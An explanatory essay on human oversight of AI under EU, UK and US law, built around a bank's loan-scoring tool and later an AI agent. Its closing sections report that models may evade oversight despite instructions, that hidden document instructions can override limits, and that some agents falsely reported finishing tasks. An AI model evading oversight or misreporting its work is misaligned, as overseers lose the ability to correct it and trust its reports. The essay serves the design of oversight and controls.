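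The third definition supports the same conclusion, because it doesn't mention gates. A trained officer who has time to read the payslips and who overturns bad scores seems to meet every part of it. Baum and Laux separately require the overseer to stand outside the decision process, as part of what they mean by oversight. In an example from AESIA, a system proposes insulin doses, and a doctor checks each one against the patient's blood values before the patient fills the pump. It would be strange to say that the doctor isn't overseeing the system just because each dose needs the doctor's approval.

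So the theory needs a small amendment to say that approval is compatible with oversight but does not amount to it. The bank still can't prove oversight by pointing to a signature. Baum and Laux also still have a good reason to care about position, since an officer who approves single files is badly placed to notice patterns.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. AESIA uses "on the loop" only for correcting a system after it has acted, and discourages this because the harm may be hard to undo. Baum and Laux would also use the term for a veto window, which avoids that problem.

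The article in In Principle also makes the timing of human review depend on whether people can undo the output. For example, when software removes students from an exam for cheating, someone must examine each case before the removal, because a student can't get the exam back. Where people can reverse the output, the article would accept a later review of selected cases, such as those that applicants challenge, ideally with periodic tests of others. A loan refusal is in between, because the bank can reverse it in a minute, but the applicant may already have lost the car they wanted to buy.

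### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The demand for "meaningful human control" began in the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what such control requires. They agree that being in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two other conditions, neither of which requires the person to be inside or outside the process.

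The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If the reasons or facts had been different, the result should have been different too. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A loan model could make the same kind of mistake by treating people who apply at night as unreliable. The officer's signature corrects this only if the officer would have refused to sign when the payslips contradicted the model's output.

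The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the software firm's engineers know that the model is poor at judging young borrowers, but think that lending decisions are the bank's business. The loan officer accepts responsibility for each decision but believes that the score is equally reliable for everyone. Each has only half of the required understanding, so nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

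Both conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "way of deciding" to include machines and the organisations around them.

A person can control a system without approving every output. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that people can in principle control a system from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough to do so. Their position allows limits to be set in advance, provided that whoever sets them knows what the system will do within them.

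Meaningful control is still different from oversight. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it, and so can a bank manager who knowingly uses a loan tool to exclude an ethnic minority. Both are fully responsible for what happens, and the account of meaningful control is meant to secure that responsibility. Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise the harm, so the account can supplement the third definition but not replace it. Baum and Laux also regard it as a complement to their own.

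### What the bank must add to the signature

The officer's signature shows that a person was present when the bank made its decision. The bank has to add several things to turn that presence into oversight, and the AI Act expressly requires only some of them.

| What the bank adds | What goes wrong without it | Basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the tool's weaknesses and on lending | The officer can't recognise a bad score | Article 26(2) |
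| Enough time, and freedom to reject a score without penalty | The officer could object but never does | Article 26(2), as "authority" and "support" |
| A judgement by the officer before the score appears | Nobody can tell agreement from copying | None expressly, unless the firm's instructions require it |
| A second person who studies results across many files | Patterns stay hidden | Article 26(5) requires monitoring, but not by a separate person |
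| A route from objections to changes in the tool | The same error returns the next day | Article 26(5), at least when the tool may put people's rights at risk |
| Regular practice at assessing files without the tool | The officer forgets how to disagree | Arguably part of "competence" in Article 26(2) |
| One person who understands the tool and answers for its results | The firm and the officer each rely on the other | None expressly |

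The first two additions matter most, because the others achieve little if the officer can't recognise a bad score or is afraid to reject it. The Act also requires both, so a bank that has only the officer's signature does not meet its duty, whether or not it also needs gates and switches.

Practice without the tool is easy to overlook because skipping it does no damage at first. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that used to give them that practice. The bank's experienced officers learned to judge borrowers before the tool arrived, but officers hired next year may never have assessed a loan without a score. The bank could give every officer a few files a week with the score hidden, which would also provide the independent judgements required in the third row.

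A small lender may have only one loan officer and nobody else to review the results. Baum and Laux recognise that the approver is sometimes the only plausible overseer, and in such cases they would add a structurally independent person at another layer. That person need not work for the lender. The recital allows the two people who verify a face match to come from different organisations, and Article 26 does not seem to prevent a small lender from paying an outside analyst to review its refusals once a month. The analyst would need access to the logs and the authority to have the tool stopped.

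## Rules that human involvement does switch on or off

Nothing the loan officer does takes the bank's tool outside the AI Act. But some other laws, and two exceptions within the Act, apply or not depending on what a person contributes.

Suppose the bank lets its repayment calculator send out refusals overnight. The AI Act very probably doesn't cover the calculator, because people wrote the rules it follows. But Article 22 of the GDPR does cover the refusals, because it restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing and nobody took part in these. The loan tool, by contrast, is an AI system, but its refusals may fall outside Article 22 if the officer really decides them.

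| Rule | What human involvement can remove | How much involvement is enough |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on automated decisions and the right to human intervention | A person who can change the result and actually considers it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Similar safeguards, with weaker limits | "Meaningful" involvement |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The high-risk duties | No amount by itself, because the system's task must also be minor |
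| AI Act, Article 50(4) | The duty to label certain AI-written text | A check of the substance, plus someone with editorial responsibility |
| US exclusion for clinical software | Regulation as a medical device | A clinician who is able to review the basis of the advice |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A bias audit, its publication and notice to candidates | Enough that the software's output does not dominate the decision |

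### What "solely" means in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's recitals gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may leave such a decision entirely to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

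These protections no longer apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. A refused applicant may then lose the right to learn how the software reached its score, which is probably what they most want to know. But they can still ask the bank for a copy of their data and have errors corrected, however the bank made its decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far when it suggests that people in this position have no GDPR protection at all.

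Baum and Laux call a human in the loop a gate, and note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring one. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not count, so an officer who confirmed 400 results a day without reading them would not take those decisions outside the article.

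Two officers using the same software could therefore produce different legal results. A refusal falls outside Article 22 if the officer reads the payslips, but probably not if the officer only clicks to confirm it. A similar instability was a reason not to define AI by how much control its users have. It is less of a problem here because Article 22 regulates decisions, and the bank that makes them can find out how its officers work, whereas a software firm that sells to fifty banks can't.

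The veto window doesn't help the bank avoid Article 22 either. If no officer looks at a refusal before the day ends, no person has contributed to it. The supervisor may be providing useful oversight under the AI Act, but the decision is probably still solely automated.

### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. It calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells these scores to lenders and other businesses. After a lender refused someone a loan based on SCHUFA's information, the applicant asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

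The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. It held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court later held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach such a result.

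If the bank bought its scores from an agency and its officers nearly always refused low scorers, the judgment would apply quite directly. It applies less clearly to the bank's own tool, because the bank both calculates the score and makes the decision. But a court could still ask how heavily the officers rely on the score.

That would be hard to measure. Suppose officers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. They may be copying the tool, or they may be reading every file and finding that the tool is usually right. Files in which the payslips contradicted the score would be better evidence than the overall rate, because a careful officer would have overruled the score in some of them.

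The AI Act applies to credit agencies on a different basis. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission gives the example of an agency that passes its scores to others, who use them to decide on loans or housing. The scoring system is high-risk even though the agency doesn't make those decisions. The AI Act classifies the system by its intended purpose, whereas the test in *SCHUFA* is how strongly the customers rely on the score.

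The EU may loosen Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to clarify that a solely automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for a lender to justify automatic refusals. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so human involvement would still affect whether the article applies. A separate proposal led to the July 2026 amendment of the AI Act, which did not change the GDPR.

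Legislators have also begun to grant similar rights without this condition. Under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output. A bank cannot avoid either obligation by showing that an officer took part in the decision.

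### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. A credit score is profiling, so a British bank whose officers rely heavily on one would have some trouble showing that their involvement is meaningful.

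But the bank would also have less reason to make a doubtful claim that a person took part, because the claim would spare it fewer obligations. Under these provisions, in force since February 2026, an organisation generally no longer needs a contract, a law or consent to automate a significant decision. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. For other data, the organisation mainly has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

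The government can also specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful. This could give banks more certainty than a case-by-case test, but it could also let a minister declare a fairly superficial review sufficient.

### Exemptions for minor tasks in the AI Act

The July 2026 amendment left the AI Act's two exceptions unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, shows that legislators added only paragraphs on product safety to Article 6. In Article 50, they changed only the paragraph on codes of practice.

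A system can be exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3) if its task meets one of four conditions. The table shows how the European Commission's draft guidelines distinguish tasks that qualify from those that don't.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking applications, or marking documents as "useful" |
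| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in decisions | Showing that a decision departs from earlier ones | Proposing a new assessment based on criteria learned from earlier ones |
| Preparatory task | Finding legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

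In some of the Commission's examples, a person's role affects whether a system qualifies. One system summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides whether to grant healthcare benefits. It qualifies partly because the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. Another system, which transcribes and summarises interviews with benefits applicants, qualifies if the case handler is present and can check the summary.

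A system that recommended granting or refusing the benefit would not be doing merely preparatory work, even with the same case handler involved. The Commission says that a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role.

The condition on decision patterns gives human review its largest role. Suppose software detects that a teacher has marked an essay much lower than similar ones. The software may not replace or influence the completed mark "without proper human review", which implies that it may prompt a change if someone reviews the case properly. According to the European Commission, the review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must take into account both what the first assessor considered and the software's result. The software must also explain the discrepancy, because a flag alone gives the reviewer little to assess.

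A lender probably couldn't use this condition by having its officers decide first and letting software check their decisions afterwards. If the software checks a decision by scoring the applicant again, it is profiling the applicant, which rules out the exemption. Evaluating the officers instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the Commission also counts it as profiling when a system looks for unusual hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics.

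The software firm also could not avoid the rules by dividing the loan tool into several simple programs, with one extracting income from payslips, another sorting the files and a third calculating the score. The Commission would treat them as a single system if their combined output materially influenced the decision.

These distinctions matter because the provider and deployer of an exempt system don't have to meet the high-risk duties. The provider makes the assessment itself and needs no one's approval, but it must record its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. In July 2026 the European Union reduced the information the provider must register but kept both duties. Authorities can ask for the assessment and can fine a provider that misclassifies its system to avoid the rules.

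The final guidelines may still change some of these boundaries. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year.

### Text that somebody has checked

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

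The European Commission (2026) explains both conditions in its July guidelines on Article 50. Reviewers need relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and they must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. An editor can instead control the text, but needs the authority to approve, change or reject it on substantive grounds. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have an editorial policy or ask another AI system to review the text.

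If the bank is a listed company, the investor reports on its website can fall under this rule. If AI drafts part of a report, the bank has to label the text unless someone who understands the accounts checks the figures and claims, and the bank takes editorial responsibility. Correcting only the spelling is not enough. If the bank then uses AI to make the checked report more readable and this changes its substance, the exception no longer applies.

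The Commission also expects deployers who take responsibility to publish the identity and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or function. Readers then have somebody to complain to instead of a label, which seems a reasonable exchange if the review took place, but they can't see whether it did.

Some of the Commission's examples show that a high standard may be hard to maintain. The Commission accepts AI-generated safety warnings that a public official approves before release, but elsewhere says that cursory approval is insufficient. An official with two minutes to issue a flood warning may have to choose between checking it properly and sending it on time. They could label the warning instead, which takes less time.

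There is no similar exception for deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing. An editor who carefully checks an AI-made video of a politician must still disclose its origin, although a lighter form of disclosure is enough for evidently artistic or satirical works. The difference makes sense because a fact-checker can establish that a paragraph is true, but checking a fabricated video doesn't change the fact that the politician never gave the speech.

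### Advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, the opportunity for human review helps determine whether clinical software counts as a medical device. To be excluded under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software must support a health professional's decisions using medical information, without analysing images or signals such as scans or heart traces. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

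The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The FDA advises developers to describe in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. Software for time-critical decisions generally does not qualify for the exclusion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its recommendations. The FDA previously expected software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

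This test concerns what the software makes possible. The software does not become a medical device if a doctor never reads its explanations. So developers can predict their legal position much better than under Article 22, where the conduct of each reviewer matters. But software can fall outside the FDA's device rules without anyone showing that doctors actually review its advice.

Congress gave developers a choice between making software whose advice a professional can check and accepting the ordinary regulation of medical devices. The exclusion may look circular, as the wide reading of the AI Act's definition does, but it does not release developers from a duty because they have fulfilled it. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often professionals check the software's advice.

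### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows most clearly what such a condition can do in practice, because researchers and auditors have both checked compliance. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

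The law covers a tool only if it is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The weighting test is easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose a bank hiring loan officers bases 40% of each candidate's total score on an interview, 35% on a software score and 25% on experience. The software does not have the largest weight, so, read literally, that part of the test does not cover it. But if every candidate scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 in the interview, the interview can change the total by at most 0.4 points. If the software's scores range from 1 to 10, they can change it by 3.15 points. The software would then largely determine the ranking,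 even though the interview has more official weight.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied the law's first months. Their 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and recorded how easily an ordinary job applicant could find them. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have used one but decided that a person had enough influence over the decision for the law not to apply. Without a report, an outsider can't tell either kind of employer from one that ignored the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

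In nearly all the published audits, every group's selection rate was above 80% of the highest group's, the threshold in a common rule of thumb for American discrimination cases. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not cover them. The researchers suggest that this discretion may help explain the pattern.

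The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found that enforcement was also weak. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right department.

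The condition about human involvement therefore can't fully explain the low numbers in *Null Compliance*. Some employers probably disregarded the law because nobody was likely to catch them. But the two weaknesses make each other worse, because an inspector who finds no audit report still has to learn how the company makes its decisions before concluding that it broke the law.

The EU's exemption for minor tasks leaves more evidence. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must register the system and keep a record of its reasons, so an authority at least knows which systems to check. Registration doesn't help when a provider decides that its system isn't on the Annex III list at all, because the provider then registers nothing.

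### The incentive to claim a human role

If involving a person removes a burdensome duty, companies have a reason to say a person is involved. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They think the phrase "human in the loop" makes humanwashing easy because it suggests safety without specifying what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether the intervention has any effect. They recommend asking what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence there is of that effect.

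The paper is an argument about language and incentives, and doesn't measure how often companies do this. The New York study is consistent with that argument but cannot establish why the employers published nothing. Still, the incentive is hard to doubt, because hiring an officer to click "confirm" may cost less than meeting the duties that the click removes, and an outsider can rarely tell that officer from a diligent one.

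The EU nearly created another such incentive in its law on compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people seeking compensation for harm involving AI when they had to prove that someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had led to the system's harmful output. But a recital excluded harm caused by a human assessment and a human act when the AI had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that tracing the cause in such a case would be no harder than if no AI had been involved.

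In 2024, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter criticised the loopholes in the proposal. Wilson and colleagues cite her analysis and argue that the exclusion encouraged companies to say their systems had a human in the loop without giving details.

The Commission's reasoning was also doubtful. Suppose an applicant suspects that the bank's tool marks down people from their district, and the officer followed its score. The applicant can easily establish that the officer refused the loan. To show that the refusal was wrongful, they would still need evidence about the model, and the officer's signature makes that evidence no easier to obtain. The Commission announced the withdrawal of the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so neither this incentive nor the help for claimants took effect.

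A defender of such conditions can reply that the alternative is to regulate everything. Without Article 6(3), a program that sorts school applications by grade would need much the same risk management, logs and technical documentation as one that decides whom to admit. If newspapers had to label every article in which AI had rewritten a sentence, readers might ignore the labels. Conditions can also reward good conduct, because a publisher that wants to avoid the label has to check its facts, and a developer that wants to stay outside the FDA's device rules has to explain its software's advice.

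This defence works when the person's involvement removes the danger that the rule addresses. Fact-checking reduces the risk that AI-written text misleads readers, so lifting the labelling duty for checked text makes sense. Article 22 protects people from decisions that nobody has considered, and an officer who really considers the application largely addresses that concern.

The defence is much weaker for Local Law 144. A bias audit measures differences between groups, which a hiring manager can't see by interviewing one candidate at a time. The manager may in good faith give the interview more weight than the software's score, while the score still puts women at a disadvantage. The manager's involvement then removes the audit but does little about the bias it is meant to detect.

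Likewise, an officer who reads every file at the bank may satisfy the concern behind Article 22, but still can't see the gaps in the loan tool's training data. The officer's work is therefore a good reason to lift the restriction on automated decisions, but not the AI Act's requirements on data and testing.

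## Why some systems are harder to oversee than others

The AI Act's oversight duty still applies when the loan officer takes part in each decision, but the officer's involvement changes what the software firm and the bank must do to meet it. Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate" with a high-risk system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Paragraph 21 of the European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system likewise treats autonomy as a factor in designing oversight.

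Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures vary with the system, but Article 14(1) still requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk system effectively, however hard that is. A simple tool might need only a clear screen and a short manual, while a complicated one might need alarms, spending limits and a team of analysts.

A tool can need oversight measures even if people can easily control it. Ease of control is not one of the three factors in Article 14(3), and a tool that is easy to stop can still do serious harm. For example, a wrongly refused applicant loses the loan whether an officer or the software sent the letter.

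Low autonomy even makes one part of the duty harder. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the provision on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions. The loan tool is such a system, so its maker has to plan for an officer who stops reading the files, though not for letters that go out overnight.

### What makes a system easy or hard to oversee

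Speed mainly affects whether anyone can intervene, which depends on the time between an output and its effect rather than on how fast the system calculates. The loan tool produces a score almost instantly, but the officer can still read the file before the letter goes out. Software that disconnects part of an electricity grid to prevent damage may have to act within a fraction of a second, so people can only set its thresholds beforehand and study its actions afterwards. Many systems are fast only because their designers saw no reason for a delay, and adding one is often the easiest way to make oversight possible.

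The more outputs a system produces, the more time people must spend monitoring them. A large number of outputs can also make a provider's explanations of them useless. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a million machine-readable justifications don't help if no human can read them, even if each one is correct.

When people can't tell how a system reached its output, they have trouble interpreting the output and learning the system's limits. If the system runs on another company's general-purpose model, even the provider may not know how it reached its output. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers need detailed knowledge of the model's behaviour to comply with Article 14, and that the Act doesn't make the model's developer disclose enough of it. Opacity is less of a problem if someone can check the output by other means.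 For example, a programmer can test AI-written code by running it, but a loan officer has no such test for a prediction that somebody will default next year.

How late a person can step in depends on whether the result can be undone. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough if they are irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. Their examples include payments, emails to outsiders and changes to a live database. For such actions, they would require a confirmation prompt beforehand, a way to undo the action where technically possible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

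Long chains of actions create a different problem, because each step can be reasonable even when the overall result is not. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It declines some meetings because the slot is taken and others because the topic is peripheral. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The group leader would object to this pattern but might have approved each refusal individually.

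Finally, Article 14(4)(e) requires a way to interrupt a system so that it halts "in a safe state", and some systems have no such state. If the bank stops the loan tool, the unsent decisions stay unsent, but if it stops software halfway through paying out a loan, the money may have left the bank before the contract was recorded. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly point out that rollbacks need a safe state to return to. They also doubt that emergency stops will work well for AI agents, because someone has to anticipate the events that should trigger a stop. This objection is strongest for automatic triggers, since a person with a stop button can react to something nobody foresaw if they notice it in time.

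### How many reviewers the bank needs

Suppose the bank wants an officer to spend six minutes on each of its 400 daily loan files. That takes 40 hours a day, so the bank needs five reviewers working eight hours each. This is expensive, but a bank could do it.

Suppose the bank replaces the tool with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out steps using other software, without asking permission for each one. For every applicant, the agent requests missing payslips, queries a credit agency, compares the figures, calculates a score and sends a letter. If this takes 50 actions per application, the same 400 applications produce 20,000 actions a day. Reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take about 167 hours a day, the work of 21 full-time reviewers. The bank would need four times as many people as before to handle the same number of applications, which would defeat the purpose of buying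 the agent.

The bank could instead review only some of the actions. The table compares several ways of choosing them, assuming that 100 of the 400 applicants have scores near the cut-off.

| What people review | Number a day | Time for each | Total hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 20,000 | 30 seconds | 167 | 21 |
| A random 5% of actions | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8.3 | About 1 |
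| Every decision before the letter goes out | 400 | 6 minutes | 40 | 5 |
| Only decisions with scores near the cut-off | 100 | 6 minutes | 10 | 1 to 2 |

Random sampling is good at finding common faults. If a fault affects a share p of all actions, the chance that a random sample of n actions includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault in one action out of 200, a daily sample of 1,000 will include a case more than 99% of the time. But the agent commits that fault about 100 times a day, and the sample misses 95 of those cases on average. If a serious error happens only once a day, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. Sampling therefore helps the bank detect common faults but does little to protect a particular applicant.

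Under risk-based escalation, the software sends the most worrying cases to a person. Nannini and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where a person should look more carefully at scores close to the decision threshold because the decision is important and more likely to be wrong. They believe that Article 14 requires this adjustment for each action an agent takes, and that no existing infrastructure can do it. That reading is stricter than the text, since Article 14(3) refers to the risks of the system, not of each action. Escalation is still a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but it misses any applicant the model is confidently wrong about.

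The bank could also escalate every action that it can't undo. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the bank would have to check 160 actions a day, which would take two reviewers if each check took six minutes. But almost half of the actions in the study were software engineering, and the study counts an email to a customer as irreversible. The loan agent sends at least one letter to each applicant, so by that standard at least 2% of its actions are irreversible, and the bank would again need five reviewers.

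Those five reviewers would also know less than before. With the old tool, an officer reading a file saw the documents the applicant had submitted, but with the agent, the officer sees only what the agent requested and kept. If the agent never requested last year's accounts from a self-employed applicant, the file may still look complete.

When an agent's action needs human review, Nannini and colleagues recommend suspending only the other actions that depend on it. The agent could continue to collect payslips from other applicants while an officer considers a refusal. They warn that if all work stopped during reviews, the delays would encourage organisations to reduce oversight.

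The bank can avoid some reviews by setting limits in advance. If the agent has no access to the payment system, nobody needs to check whether it has paid out a loan by mistake. The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, adopted a general limit of this kind in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, it advises against letting an agent process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting people all at once without human oversight. The loan agent does all three, since it reads documents from strangers, sees payment histories and sends decisions. The bank could let it prepare the letters but have an officer send them. However, limits also block some useful actions, and someone has to foresee which actions are dangerous.

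### Why instructions are not enough for agents

The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents, but Nannini and colleagues explain that agents meet its definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), and that the rules that apply depend on what the agent does. An agent that processes invoices is usually not high-risk, but one that evaluates people's creditworthiness is. There is little official advice on how to oversee agents. In an answer about agents on its website, the European Commission calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage". The draft international guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is not much help either, because Nannini and colleagues find that it is written for systems that present separate outputs to a human reviewer.

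Limits on an agent work only if the agent can't get around them. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's standing instruction to a language model, such as "do not delete files", is only a suggestion, because the model may not follow it or instructions hidden in a document may override it. They would enforce the limit in the software that connects the model to its tools. For example, an agent that summarises emails needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything, so the software should only let it read.

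They see two reasons why a model might evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it. Its training text contains many examples of people and organisations avoiding supervision. Further training may also have rewarded successful results, and evasion may sometimes have earned the reward. They conclude that instructions alone cannot guarantee how the model will behave, so providers also need to constrain it from outside.

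An agent's account of its own work is also unreliable. Both Nannini et al. and Baum et al. cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers tried to make working agents fail. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the computer's records showed that they had not. A bank should therefore inspect logs that the agent cannot write or edit, rather than the agent's own summary.

### Oversight that begins before the agent acts

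Baum and colleagues accept that people can't watch every action of an agent, and ask what oversight could consist of instead. They develop the idea of anticipatory involvement from Baum and Laux's earlier taxonomy, starting with the engineer Thomas Sheridan's description of a supervisor's work: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring becomes less practical as automation increases, so most of the useful work has to happen before the agent starts, in planning and teaching, and after it finishes, in learning.

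In their proposal, the person responsible for the agent writes a "normative agenda" that has four kinds of content. For the loan agent, it might look like this:

- **Purposes:** decide applications within two days, but never at the expense of accuracy.
- **Boundaries:** request documents from applicants, but do not contact their employers.
- **Considerations:** people with irregular income deserve a full assessment, even if it takes longer.
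- **Escalation triggers:** pass the file to an officer if the payslips and bank statements conflict.

After the agent has worked for a while, the bank inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Suppose the bank finds that the agent closes applications when documents are more than a week late, and that most of the applicants affected are self-employed. The agenda had no rule about this because nobody had thought of it, but the next version can include one.

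A manager delegates work to an employee in a similar way, but an employee brings professional training and an understanding of what the organisation expects. The manager can also ask whether the employee sees why something is important. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent has no such background, and a conversation may not change how it behaves. The bank must therefore write down much more for the agent than it would for a new loan officer.

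They argue that this can work only if the technology meets three conditions. The agenda must be able to express reasons and exceptions, because a fixed list of rules will not fit every case. People must be able to compare the agent's behaviour with the agenda across many actions. And revisions must take effect quickly and reliably, without retraining the model each time.

A lawyer could object that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system while it is in use, whereas a bank writes the agenda beforehand. Baum and colleagues answer that writing, running and inspecting form a cycle that continues throughout the agent's deployment. That answer is convincing if the bank does revise its agenda, but not if it writes the limits once and never looks at them again. Advance limits can't replace the ability to override or stop the system, which Article 14(4) requires separately. Baum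 and colleagues agree that both are necessary, and their escalation triggers are meant to bring a person back in while the agent is running.

They also admit that the agenda could create an illusion of control. A bank might keep a well-written document and inspect the agent regularly without changing anything the agent does. Their conditions make this easier to recognise but don't prevent it. A simple test would be to count how many inspections led to a change. If a bank inspected an agent every month for two years and never revised the document, either the first version was very good or nobody was reading the results.

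The proposal also helps to separate the software firm's failures from the bank's. The bank is at fault if it writes a poor agenda or skips the inspections, and the software firm is responsible if the agent doesn't follow a good agenda. Sometimes an applicant may be harmed although neither company did anything wrong. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the agenda still owes the applicant an explanation, because they had the chance to take precautions, but doesn't necessarily deserve blame. This is a moral claim, and a fine under the AI Act would still require a breach.

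### How people supervise agents in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, normally asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people who stop approving each step don't necessarily stop overseeing. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have changed from gates to switches.

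Anthropic studied the actions of its customers' agents and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers used Claude to classify the actions, and it sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

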